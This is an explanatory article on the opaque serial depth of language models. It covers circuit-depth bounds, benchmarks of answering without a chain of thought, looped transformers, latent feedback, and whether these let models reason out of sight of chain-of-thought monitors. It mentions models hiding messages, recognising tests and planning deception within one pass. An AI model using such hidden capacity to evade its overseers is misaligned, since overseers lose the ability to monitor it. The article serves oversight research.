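$$\mathrm{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\; \max_{P \text{ in } C}\; \mathrm{Length}(P)$$

where $C$ ranges over all circuits that compute $f$ with a number of gates polynomial in $S$, and $P$ over the paths through the circuit. The limit on size excludes giant lookup tables. A gate may combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or apply a smooth or piecewise smooth function to one number. Adding $n$ numbers therefore takes $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ steps. Nobody can search through all possible circuits, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues take the circuit that the network's own code describes. Its depth is an upper bound, because a shallower circuit for the same function may exist.

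These are the rules that gave the small network with two hidden layers a depth of 9. For a large example, take Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 62 layers and 5,376 numbers in the residual stream at each position. For an input of $T$ tokens, one of its layers has these parts:

| Part of the layer | Steps in a row |
|---|---|
| Four normalisation steps, 19 each | 76 |
| Attention, apart from sums over positions | 55 |
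| Two sums over positions in attention | $2\log_2 T$ |
| Feed-forward step | 32 |
| Two additions to the residual stream | 2 |

Only ten layers attend to the whole input. The other 52 attend to a window of 1,024 tokens, so their two sums always take 20 steps and each layer takes 185. Looking up the tokens at the start and producing the scores at the end adds another 52 steps:

$$52 \times 185 + 10 \times (165 + 2\log_2 T) + 52 = 11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$$

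At the model's maximum of 128,000 tokens, the bound is 11,662. The smallest model in the family, Gemma 3 1B, has a bound of 4,490.

Unlike the depth of TC0 circuits, this bound grows with input length, because each gate takes at most two numbers. Doubling the input adds one step to each of the 20 sums over positions outside the windowed layers. Going from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens raises the bound by only about 1%.

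The total of 11,662 is more useful for comparing designs than as a count of reasoning steps. Nearly half of the fixed part of each layer is normalisation, which only rescales vectors, and much of the rest is additions inside long sums. In a design with recurrent layers, by comparison, the bound grows in proportion to the input length. If a model could store hidden vectors in a lasting memory, read them back and process them further, no bound based on its layers and input length would hold.

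Brown-Cohen and colleagues also published a program that computes the bound in seconds but overestimates it by about 28%. It gave 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion active parameters and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They conclude that splitting the feed-forward step into experts probably reduces depth. Part of the gap comes from the number of layers, since the mixture-of-experts model had 28 and Gemma 3 12B has 48. The figures per layer still differ, at 146 and 235.

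### What counts as readable?

The calculation depends on which points people accept as readable. If the chain of thought stopped being readable, the longest opaque path would run through the whole chain instead of one pass. To judge readability, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone, or whether training mainly pushed the text to resemble human writing. Either answer can change as training continues.

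Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a standard that a developer can apply before training starts. An output counts as a readable point if it meets three conditions:

- The model first learned to produce it by imitating text or other material that people understand.
- Nobody has since added outputs without such a meaning, such as hidden vectors or invented tokens.
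- Nobody has changed the model to treat the tokens as a different kind of data, for example as a code for its internal vectors.

The measure has stricter criteria for a model's design than for the text it writes. A chain of thought counts as readable even if reinforcement learning has turned it into gibberish, because nobody can predict before training whether that will happen. Sheffield and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure alongside tests of whether people can monitor the chain.

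A more precise definition of the gates lets each one compute any function of two 32-bit numbers and limits a circuit to $10^{26}$ gates. Two 16-bit numbers then fit into one input, a multiplication and the following addition can share a gate, and normalisation can often run alongside other work. These changes lower the bound for Gemma 3 1B from 4,490 to 1,954, so figures from the two methods are not comparable.

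For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, $d$ numbers in the residual stream and an input of $S$ tokens, the new measure is roughly

$$L \cdot (4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17)$$

For GPT-3, with 96 layers, a width of 12,288 and 2,048 tokens, the formula gives 8,064. Doubling the width would raise this by only 5%, while doubling the number of layers would double it.

Developers have mostly made models larger without making them much deeper. Sheffield and colleagues find that depth in open models has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters, those a model uses for each token. From fivefold yearly growth in training computation and the rule of thumb that active parameters grow with its square root, they estimate that depth would grow by a factor of $5^{1/8}$, or about 1.22, per year and double every three to four years. No open model that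 reasons in text exceeded 17,000 on their measure. They don't know the depth of closed models, but would be surprised by one above twice that figure.

Two models depart from the trend. Kimi-K3 is deeper for its number of layers because it uses a relative of the Gated DeltaNet layer, which Sheffield and colleagues consider a modest concern for monitoring. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's depth is misleadingly high. Each of its 61 layers runs two normalisation procedures of about 100 steps, which together add 12,200 to its depth, but each procedure works on only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it can't carry out hidden reasoning. The researchers call this a flaw in their definition and suggest that a better one might weight each path by how much computation it involves.

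### Three minutes of human work

A model's depth limits what it can do in one pass, and tests without a chain of thought measure how much it does within that limit. Ward, Gould and Woodruff summarise such tests for 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Their 43 benchmarks cover mathematics, programming, knowledge, the use of software tools and safety-related tasks such as hiding messages in text. Instructions and restrictions on the output format kept the models from writing any reasoning before they answered.

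The researchers put these different tasks on one scale by using the time a person needs to do them with a calculator, paper and pencil. They had measured times for some benchmarks, ran small trials for others, and relied on estimates by Claude Opus 4.7 for the rest. They then fitted a curve for each model that relates its success rate to human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which its curve crosses 50%.

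GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about three minutes. This describes how hard the questions are, not how long the model takes. Since 2019 the horizon has doubled every 373 days, with a 95% interval from 167 to 691 days. If the trend continued, the horizon would reach about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

To check their results without relying on human times, Ward and colleagues also measured a question's difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens OpenAI's o3-mini used in a correct answer across eight attempts. GPT-5.5 correctly answered half of the questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens. On this scale, the horizon doubled every 437 days, with a narrower interval of 341 to 571 days. An immediate answer can therefore replace a fairly long written chain of reasoning, although o3-mini might write more than a problem requires.

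For comparison, an earlier study of software tasks, in which models could write out their reasoning, found a doubling time of 182 days. The two trends diverged after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues conclude that most progress since then has come from written reasoning.

The three-minute figure may be low, because an instruction to answer immediately is unusual for models trained to reason first, and a better prompt might improve their results. It is also imprecise, since the 95% interval for GPT-5.5 runs from 50 seconds to 62 minutes.

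Ward and colleagues think three minutes of human reasoning could be enough for a single decision, such as whether to follow an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test. They think it is probably too short for planning a long deception, though twenty-five minutes would allow much more.

### GPT-6 Astra does not fit the scale

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, may have passed the forecast for 2028 already. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports results on 37 of the benchmarks. The model produced no hidden reasoning tokens, and the prompt told it to give its answer as the very first token. It did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 benchmarks, with an average gain of 19.5 percentage points, but the gains were uneven:

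| Test, answered without a chain | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Abstract visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28% | 92% |
| Harder visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64% | 89% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen number puzzles | 3% | 15% |

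Astra scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks, so too few tasks were hard enough to show where it fails. A curve fitted to the 31 short-answer benchmarks gives a horizon of 2.5 hours, but the uncertainty interval has almost no upper limit. To get a usable estimate, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the horizon to 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes, and they cite the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of 30 minutes for mathematics alone.

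This result depends largely on the assumption about the imaginary tasks. With three imaginary benchmarks of 4, 8 and 16 hours, the estimate is 43 minutes. A reader of the post objected that the data give no reason to expect complete failure on long tasks. The researchers replied that the curve is uninformative without some long tasks, and that Astra already does poorly on some short ones.

Estimates from individual benchmarks vary even more. Among the 16 benchmarks that still allow an estimate, the horizon ranges from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for spotting sabotage in records of another model's actions. The middle estimates are two to three minutes, about the same as the overall figure for GPT-5.5, but they exclude every benchmark that Astra has nearly solved. Requiring an 80% success rate also reduces Astra's horizon from the headline figure to only about a minute and a half, even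 with the imaginary benchmarks.

A single number in minutes therefore describes Astra poorly. The evidence that Astra improved on GPT-5.5 is much stronger, because both models answered largely the same questions, although Astra's prompt was different and helped bring out its ability.

### Does a longer horizon come from more layers?

A model with more layers can do more steps in a row. *Think Fast*, by Ward and colleagues, reports that among open models, the time horizon doubles with every 1.3-fold increase in the number of layers. If the number of layers grows 1.22-fold per year, this alone would double the horizon about every 16 months, which is within the uncertainty of the measured trend.

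But deeper models also tend to be wider, have more parameters for storing facts, and get more or better training. A fair test would compare models that differ only in depth.

Small open models show how much the other differences matter. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, tested three of them with and without a chain. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that take two to eight steps, the results were:

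| Model | Layers | Without a chain | With a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 28 | 23.1% | 91.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13.8% | 73.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 64 | 39.9% | 93.8% |

The Llama model has more layers than the smaller Qwen model but does worse in both columns. Within benchmarks, accuracy without a chain fell steadily as problems needed more steps, while accuracy with a chain hardly changed. On MMLU and ARC-Challenge, two multiple-choice tests that rely more on knowledge, a chain added at most 4.6 points.

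Kurtulush interprets this as a bottleneck in serial depth. The pattern fits that interpretation, but a shortage of layers can't be the whole explanation, because 64 layers should be enough for eight simple calculations in a row. Perhaps the models use only some of their layers for such work, or the facts and operations they need are not available at the layers where they are needed, as in the two-hop experiments. Even in the condition without a chain of thought, the models could write up to 32 tokens, so the scores may slightly overstate what a single pass can do.

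### Do models use the depth they have?

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), Csordás, Manning and Potts studied Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models. They compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what is already there, and found that layers in the second half of the network contribute much less than those in the first. They also skipped individual layers at earlier positions in the text to see whether this changed the computation at later positions. Skipping layers in the second half had little effect on later positions, so these layers seem mainly to adjust the prediction of the next token.

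Csordás and colleagues found no evidence that models use more layers on multi-hop questions that need more steps. A network that worked through one step per layer should do so. The researchers then trained linear maps to predict the vectors of a deep model from those of a shallower one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the middle of one network corresponded to the middle of the other. This suggests that the deeper model spreads similar computations over more layers instead of adding new stages at the end.

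These results make it plausible that training leaves serial capacity unused. Training that taught a model to start a computation earlier, or to use its upper layers for further steps, could then make it much better at answering immediately, without adding layers. The later layers can still be useful as they are, since small adjustments can improve predictions. The results also concern open models that existed by 2025, and averages over many inputs could hide a few problems that do use the full depth.

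Greater computational depth would help explain why Astra improved so much. Sheffield and colleagues quote a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. They note that Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the OpenAI models just before it, so the statement doesn't rule out a substantial contribution from depth.

### Why filler can help

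Some models do better with filler tokens between the question and the answer. Ryan Greenblatt, whose earlier work Ward and colleagues extended, found that this raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 on competition mathematics from 45% to 51%. The effect is larger in Astra. In the tests reported in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, the filler was a simple count (1, 2, 3 and so on) at the end of the prompt. Starting from 77.1%, accuracy on competition mathematics changed as follows:

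| Filler tokens | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in percentage points | 2.1 | 6.5 | 9.5 | 12.4 | 11.6 |

Filler adds width but no depth, so the gain can't come from a longer path of computation. Extra width helps partly because the causal mask prevents the positions of the question's first words from using its last words, which often state what to calculate. Every filler position comes after the complete question, so hundreds of positions can process it in parallel, for instance by using different approaches or computing different intermediate results. The final position can then use the relevant results. If this explanation is right, the gain should level off once there are enough filler positions, as it does between 500 and 1,000 tokens.

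Filler could also help because models that normally reason before they answer may work better when some text comes first, even if they compute nothing useful there. The other tests don't settle whether this or extra computation explains the gains. Filler added about four points on graduate-level science questions and on a task called "hash", and it made no difference on tasks where Astra already had a perfect score. On a test of strategic reasoning with numerical answers, ten filler tokens lowered the score by 14.2 points. More room for computation shouldn't lower a score, so the filler must also affect the model in some other way.

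Patching, which Brinkmann and colleagues used on their register tokens, could separate these explanations. Researchers would replace the vectors at the filler positions with vectors from a different problem. The gain should disappear if the model stores useful results there, and mostly remain if the model only benefits from having some text before the answer.

### More steps, better shortcuts or more knowledge?

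A person who needs 20 minutes for a problem usually works through it in order, but a model that answers it immediately may solve it differently. The model's horizon can grow because it carries out more dependent steps in one pass, because it has learned a parallel method for the task, or because it knows more and has less to work out.

Knowledge explains part of the trend. Ward and colleagues say that their benchmarks include some factual recall questions. A difficult science question may take a person many minutes of searching, while a model may need only one lookup. Competition problems can also resemble ones in the training data. But knowledge is unlikely to explain Astra's jump from 1% to 55% on ARC-AGI-2, because each puzzle in that test follows its own rule. Several tests that Ward and colleagues grouped under abstract reasoning show similar gains.

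Distinguishing serial steps from shortcuts is harder. Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups without error, but it may not have needed ten serial steps. If the prompt contains all the links, pointer doubling needs only five layers for ten hops, by Sanford and colleagues' formula. If the model has to recall each link from memory, doubling doesn't help in the same way, because other positions are unlikely to have looked up the later links in advance. The same score would then be much stronger evidence of serial work.

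Astra did poorly on Sudoku and KenKen, which people solve by filling in one cell, using it to determine the next, and going back when they meet a contradiction. It improved by only 6 points on Sudoku, and on KenKen it reached 50% only for puzzles that take a person about 15 seconds. It may therefore have acquired more steps or better shortcuts for some kinds of problem, but no general way to search within a single pass.

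The most informative test would use tasks whose serial structure is known, such as tracking five cups as they are shuffled, and make them longer until the model fails. The time a task takes a person is a poor guide to its serial depth. Adding 1,000 numbers by hand takes an hour or more, yet a circuit of two-input adders needs only ten rounds. Following 300 shuffles takes a person a few minutes, but it took 24 layers in Merrill and Sabharwal's networks.

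## What changes when the same layers run more than once?

A designer who wants more serial steps in one forward pass can add layers or run the existing ones again. A network that repeats a block of layers within a pass is a looped transformer, and researchers also call the technique recurrent depth. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026, is a simple example. Sebastian Raschka, who compiles the *LLM Architecture Gallery*, explains that its vectors go through 22 layers and then through the same 22 layers again:

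```
X = embed(tokens)
repeat 2 times:
    X = layer_1(X)
    X = layer_2(X)
    ...
    X = layer_22(X)
return next_token_probabilities(X)
```

Step 23 uses the weights of layer 1, step 24 those of layer 2, and so on up to step 44, so the network is as deep as a 44-layer transformer but stores only 22 layers. About a quarter of its three billion parameters are in the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back, leaving roughly 2.25 billion for the layers. With 44 separate layers, the model would have about 5.25 billion parameters.

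The loop reduces storage but not arithmetic, since every token still goes through 44 layers' worth of calculation. It also keeps the transformer's main advantage over recurrent networks. All positions finish the first round together before starting the second, so the number of sequential steps is the same for ten tokens as for a million.

### One stored function at two depths

Running the layers a second time lets a network use an intermediate result to look up facts stored in lower layers. Suppose a 22-layer network computes in layer 15 that Dallas is in Texas, and stores in layer 9 that the capital of Texas is Austin. If the layers run twice, layer 9 runs again as step 31, after the network has identified Texas, and can look up the capital. The network can then use one copy of the fact to answer both questions that name Texas and questions that mention only Dallas.

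Zhang and colleagues showed this effect in small networks that ran one block of four layers twice. The networks could use a fact as the second step of a two-hop question even if it had never appeared in that role during training. Correcting such a fact should also change it in both steps, because there is no second copy to update.

This is still a restricted kind of function call. The whole block runs again in the same order, whether or not the problem needs it, and with two rounds each layer can do at most two lookups in a row.

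Looping does not let a network store more facts. *Beyond Parameters*, a 2025 paper that Raschka describes, measured memory and reasoning separately. Repeating layers left the amount of memorised information almost unchanged, while adding separate parameters increased it. But repetition did improve performance on multi-step mathematics problems, without any new parameters. This fits the Dallas example, in which the looped network stores no more facts than before but can use one after another.

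### Fixed, growing and learned loop counts

A looped transformer with a fixed number of rounds still has constant depth. Merrill and Sabharwal's translation into a circuit treats the 44 steps of Nanbeige4.2 as 44 separate layers, so the circuit has depth $399 + 88d_\oplus$ for every input length. The problems the model can solve therefore still lie in TC0, and it cannot track five shuffled cups at every input length unless TC0 = NC1.

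The limit disappears if the number of rounds grows with the input. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that growth in proportion to $\log n$ is enough for five cups and for graph connectivity. In the method that composes shuffles in pairs, each layer looks back twice as far as the one before (1, 2, 4 and so on). The designer of a network with separate layers can build these distances in. A repeated block has the same weights every time, so the distance has to be part of the data, for example as a number in the residual stream that doubles in each round. Ten rounds then cover 1,024 shuffles, and eleven cover 2,048.

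The network can also learn when to stop. *Universal Transformers*, the 2018 paper that introduced the basic looped design, included a version with adaptive halting. After each round, a small trained function gives every position a halting probability. The network adds up each position's probabilities across rounds and stops updating that position once the total passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.99, a position given probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 stops after the third round.

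This resembles a while-loop, because the number of repetitions depends on the data. A network that carried out Euclid's method in this way could stop as soon as the remainder was zero. But the designers also set a maximum number of rounds. If this maximum is the same for all inputs, stopping early can save time but doesn't enlarge the class of problems the network can solve. A circuit can contain every round up to the maximum and select the result from the one where the network would have stopped.

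Later models make the decision in different ways:

- *Mixture-of-Recursions* (2025) uses a small router like those that choose experts. In one version, the router assigns each token one, two or three rounds at the start. In another, it chooses before every round which tokens continue.
- A 2025 model by Geiping and colleagues compares its next-token predictions after two successive rounds and stops when they are nearly the same. This needs no trained halting function.
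- Ouro-Thinking 2.6B, from ByteDance, has a trained exit gate. Raschka points out that the published code nevertheless runs all four rounds and then selects one of the four outputs, so an early exit saves no computation.

### From a repeated layer to a working computer

*Universal Transformers* repeated a single layer. Five years later, *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) showed that a transformer run in a loop, with suitable weights, can execute a program supplied in its input. The input also contains a memory and some working space, which includes the address of the next instruction. In each round, attention fetches the instruction at that address and the numbers it refers to. The feed-forward steps calculate the result, and attention writes it to the right place in memory. The network then updates the instruction address.

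A computer needs only one type of instruction to run any program, provided it has enough memory and time. The instruction subtracts one stored number from another and, if the result is zero or negative, jumps to a given address in the program. Otherwise, the computer continues with the next instruction.

The construction adds the jump that an ordinary forward pass lacks. The layers still run in a fixed order, but the address they act on can change to any line of the program, including an earlier one. Loops, branches and function calls are therefore part of the data. Each instruction takes one round, so a program that takes 10,000 steps needs 10,000 rounds. Giannou and colleagues chose the weights by hand and used attention without a causal mask.

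Saunshi and colleagues (2025) trained a network that runs a block of $k$ layers $L$ times and compared it with an ordinary network of $kL$ layers. According to *Tying the Loop* (2026), the two performed about equally well on tasks that depend on reasoning, including addition and k-hop lookup, although the looped network had $1/L$ as many separate parameters. Saunshi and colleagues also proved that a looped transformer can simulate $T$ steps of a chain of thought in $T$ rounds, without writing out the steps.

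Geiping and colleagues applied the idea to a language model with 3.5 billion parameters, trained on 800 billion tokens. The first two layers prepare the input, the next four form the loop, and the last two produce the prediction. At the start of every round, the network combines the current vectors with the output of the first two layers, so the loop always has access to the original input.

The number of rounds varied at random during training, with an average of 32, so that users can choose the number when they run the model. Accuracy on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, mostly levelled off after about eight rounds. Results on school mathematics problems and programming tasks kept improving well beyond that.

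Two later models of similar size use fewer rounds:

| Model | Repeated layers | Rounds | Steps through layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues (2025) | 4 | 8, 32 or 64, for example | 36, 132 or 260 |
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B | 48 | 4 | 192 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 | 2 | 44 |

The first row includes the four layers outside the loop.

### Every round needs its own memory

When a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Layer 1 of Nanbeige4.2 produces different keys and values in the second round than in the first, because the vectors it receives have changed. The model therefore needs as much cache as one with 44 separate layers, and increasing the number of rounds from two to 20 would require ten times as much cache.

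Attempts to share one cache between rounds have had mixed results. The developers of Nanbeige4.2 halved the cache this way, but the model got worse, so they kept the caches separate. ByteDance reported that Ouro performed almost as well when it kept only the last round's cache for the tokens it generated. *Closing the Loop* (2026) tried this on long chains of thought in OrbitLM, a looped model with 1.86 billion parameters, and found that errors accumulated. The KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are equal, rose from 0.03 to 3.6 over 4,096 tokens. Merging the caches of all rounds into one failed completely.

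*Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026) studies a variant in which each layer repeats several times before the next layer starts. Later repetitions reuse the keys and values from the first and compute only new queries, so the cache is no larger than in a network without loops. Learned factors control how much each repetition adds.

Freezing the keys and values limits which algorithms the repetitions can carry out. A position can still follow a chain of references one link per repetition, since each new query can search for the next link. But pointer doubling requires every position to read what the others have just computed. Position 40 can jump two links at once only if position 31 has already stored its new pointer where position 40 can read it. With a frozen cache, that update is unavailable until the next layer, so ten repetitions of one layer might follow ten links rather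 than the thousand or so that doubling would reach.

### Is a loop cheaper than more layers?

Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, writes that looped transformers can match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Savings of this size are hard to reconcile with Raschka's account, in which running a layer twice takes about as much arithmetic as running two layers once. The large savings are in stored parameters. *Tying the Loop* cites a looped model called Parcae that, with 770 million parameters, matches an ordinary transformer with 1.3 billion when both train on the same data.

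*SMELT*, a September 2026 paper that Raschka summarises, compares the designs using equal computing resources. The looped version runs the middle half of the layers twice and uses narrower vectors to offset the extra computation. This reduces the parameter count, so the design adds experts to restore it, and it adjusts the attention heads to keep the cache size comparable. From experiments with up to 54 billion parameters, the paper estimates that the looped version needs 6.8% to 18% less training computation to predict text equally well.

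The advantage of looping can depend on model size. In the *Mixture-of-Recursions* experiments, the ordinary transformer did best at the smallest scale, 135 million parameters. At larger scales, looped models with a router matched or often beat it, especially with small training budgets, but several of the designs performed very similarly at the largest budget.

More rounds are not always better either. The Nanbeige developers found that a third round brought only a small gain and made training slower and less stable. A loop can help when the model generates text, though. OrbitLM can propose several tokens after a single round each and then check them with the full number of rounds, so it does not need the separate small model that developers often use to propose tokens. Together with a cache that stores numbers in eight bits, this made generation 1.7 to 2.2 times as fast.

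Developers can also convert an existing model into a looped one instead of training one from the start. *UpLoop* (2026) did this with Ling-3.0 Tiny, a mixture-of-experts model that uses one billion of its seven billion parameters per token. With three rounds, the model's average score on 17 benchmarks rose from 50.98 to 55.01, and its score improved on every benchmark. It gained 3.6 points on competition mathematics and 9.1 on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning together.

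### A loop in a model of 750 billion parameters

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, announced GLM-5.4 on November 23, 2026. The model runs 28 of its layers twice and has about 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says it is about as capable as models with two to three trillion parameters.

Z.ai started from GLM-5, an ordinary transformer it had already trained. According to iXBT's *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4* (2026), the company had found that looped models trained from scratch did worse than ordinary transformers given the same amount of compute. In a controlled test with 30 billion parameters, converting a trained model into a looped one brought a marked improvement and raised the total cost of training by only about 10%.

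This finding and the Nanbeige developers' better results from training with the loop from the start can both be true. The Nanbeige developers compared two ways of producing a looped model, while Z.ai compared a looped model with an ordinary one. A loop might work best if training includes it throughout and still not be worth the extra computation during most of that training.

GLM-5.4 improved most in mathematics, scientific reasoning and tasks with long inputs. Inc. Russia reports that the model wrote 10% to 14% fewer reasoning tokens on some benchmarks, which suggests that the second round replaces some of the written steps. It doesn't always write fewer, because it sometimes spends too long rechecking its conclusions. Z.ai is studying how to give hard problems more rounds than easy ones, and it plans to increase both parameters and depth in its next model.

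### What OpenAI has disclosed about Astra

Two days before GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* attributed part of the model's performance to an unusual technique. An anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development said the technique was recurrent depth. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of computation in the company's current models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

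Pachocki neither confirmed nor denied that Astra has a loop. Hashim (2026) reports in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that when a journalist asked for details, OpenAI referred back to this statement. According to Kahn, Pachocki also promised more information about the architecture. Raschka wrote the week after the release that a loop was highly likely, but he still had no official confirmation. An ordinary transformer with up to twice as many layers as GPT-4 would fit Pachocki's statement equally well.

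The number of rounds is also unknown. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a forum post from early September, guesses three or four, assuming Astra has somewhat fewer separate layers than GPT-4. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's layer count, so outsiders cannot use the factor of two to calculate Astra's.

Raschka doubts that a loop explains much of Astra's improvement and gives more credit to better training methods and data. The modest gains in the *SMELT* comparison support this view, but they are gains in predicting text, and reasoning tasks may benefit more from depth.

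### Loops that run from token to token

A looped transformer repeats its layers within one forward pass. Another kind of loop carries hidden vectors from one generated token to the next, so the hidden computation can get deeper as the text gets longer.

The *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (August 2026) does this with latent feedback. After the network chooses a token, it mixes the token's embedding with the final vector from the position that predicted it. A learned gate controls the mixture, which becomes the input for the next pass. An intermediate result from the top layer can therefore return to layer 1 even if the chosen token doesn't express it. In a 32-layer network, generating 100 tokens would allow a hidden path through about 3,200 layers.

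In experiments with a one-billion-parameter base model, latent feedback shortened the chains of thought on MATH500 while maintaining or improving accuracy. The shortening disappeared after instruction tuning. The experiments did not test whether extra layers would also shorten the chains, so they do not show that feedback was necessary.

A latent chain of thought carries out its reasoning steps without writing tokens. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Hao and colleagues began with written reasoning and gradually replaced its steps with vectors that the network feeds directly back to itself, so that it writes only the final answer. This helped in problems that require search, because a vector can represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a written token commits the model to one.

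Latent feedback makes training hard to parallelize, the same problem that led designers to give up recurrence. If the input at position 1,000 includes the final vector from position 999, training has to process the text in order or approximate the feedback. The feedback adds little overhead during generation, because the model already produces its tokens one at a time.

The recurrent layers in Olmo Hybrid also carry information from token to token, but in a more limited way. Layer 5's running summary at one position passes to layer 5 at the next position, never down to layer 4. The path from the first token to the last is long, but because the updates are linear, much of the computation along it can be done in far fewer sequential steps.

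These designs differ in how much computation can take place without passing through readable text:

| Design with $L$ layers | What a new token's pass receives from earlier ones | Longest hidden path over $T$ generated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | chosen tokens, and vectors at the same layer | $L$ layers |
| Looped transformer, $R$ rounds | the same, with a separate cache for each round | $RL$ layers |
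| Linear recurrent layers | also a running state in each layer | grows with $T$, but linear updates combine in order $\log T$ rounds |
| Latent feedback | also the final vector, at layer 1 | about $TL$ layers |

Small engineering choices can move a model from one row to another. For example, one of Ouro's caching methods keeps only the last round's cache for generated tokens. In its first round, a new token then reads keys and values that earlier tokens produced in their fourth. It can process them for three more rounds and pass the result to the next token in the same way. Each token therefore adds 144 layers to the longest hidden path, even though the model still runs only four rounds. A limit on hidden depth would have to cover the cache as well as the loop count.

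### Does a loop hide more than extra layers would?

Researchers use the word "neuralese" for reasoning that a model does in vectors people cannot read. The report about Astra alarmed many of them because developers currently rely on the chain of thought to check what their models are doing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to have crossed one of the industry's few red lines.

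The main reply to the concern that repeating layers makes a network harder to monitor is that only the total depth matters. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the example of a four-layer network that runs layers 2 and 3 three times. A token passes through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, which is eight steps. An ordinary eight-layer network has the same number of steps between written tokens, and nobody objected when developers added layers in the past. By this reasoning, a 32-layer network that runs twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer network that runs once. One forum post suggests it may even be slightly easier, because shared weights restrict what the second pass can do.

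Measures of opaque serial depth, the longest computation between readable outputs, support the comparison because they count steps rather than separate weights. Raschka adds that a shorter chain of thought is not necessarily less honest. OpenAI's small model GPT-5.6 Luna writes about 80% more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol for similar results, and he sees no sign that people regard Sol as much harder to interpret. He notes that OpenAI found Astra's reasoning somewhat harder to monitor than Sol's, mostly because the chains were shorter and less informative. A loop could contribute to this, but the chains could also be shorter because the model makes fewer mistakes and needs fewer corrections.

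Equal depth is a good answer to the question of what a model can hide today, but it doesn't settle what a model could hide later. Ryan Greenblatt objected that Pachocki's statement would also be true of a model whose number of rounds is adjustable and currently set low. An ordinary transformer can't get deeper after training, and a very deep one is slow and expensive to train from the start. With a loop, a developer could do most of the training with few rounds and raise the number later, perhaps after a little more training.

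The evidence is mixed on how far developers can increase the number of rounds. Geiping and colleagues' model works with 64 rounds, twice its training average, but the number of rounds varied throughout its training. The Nanbeige developers gained little from a third round, and GLM-5.4 has only two. More rounds also use more computing time and cache for every token, which leaves less of a fixed budget for written reasoning. In the Parcae experiments, however, the most efficient way to use a larger training budget was to increase the number of rounds along with the amount of data. If this also holds for the largest models, the number of rounds would rise even if no one intended to hide reasoning.

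People also disagree about how much depth should cause concern. The forum post quotes a threshold from Fabien Roger, who considers a model to still rely mainly on text if no hidden path exceeds 100,000 serial operations. Roger counts about 400 in one pass of GPT-3, so his threshold would allow 250 rounds. Geoffrey Irving considers such limits far too generous. Specialists in circuit complexity told him that a bound on depth is useful only if it is very low.

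The results on parallel algorithms support Irving. Going from 24 layers to 48 raises the number of shuffles from about 310 to about 10,000, according to the line that Merrill and Sabharwal fitted to their trained networks. Doubling the depth can therefore multiply the length of the problem by about 32, at least if repeated layers are as useful as separate ones. For a calculation with no parallel shortcut, doubling the depth only doubles the number of steps.

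Tests of how well Astra answers without written reasoning can show what it does at its present depth, but not whether OpenAI trained it with more rounds than it now uses or how much it would gain from them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with precise technical specifications, because other companies might go further even if OpenAI does not. Sheffield and colleagues have proposed that companies disclose how much reasoning their architectures allow outside the text. For a looped model, a useful disclosure would include the range of rounds used in training, the number now in use, and whether any round can read another round's cache.
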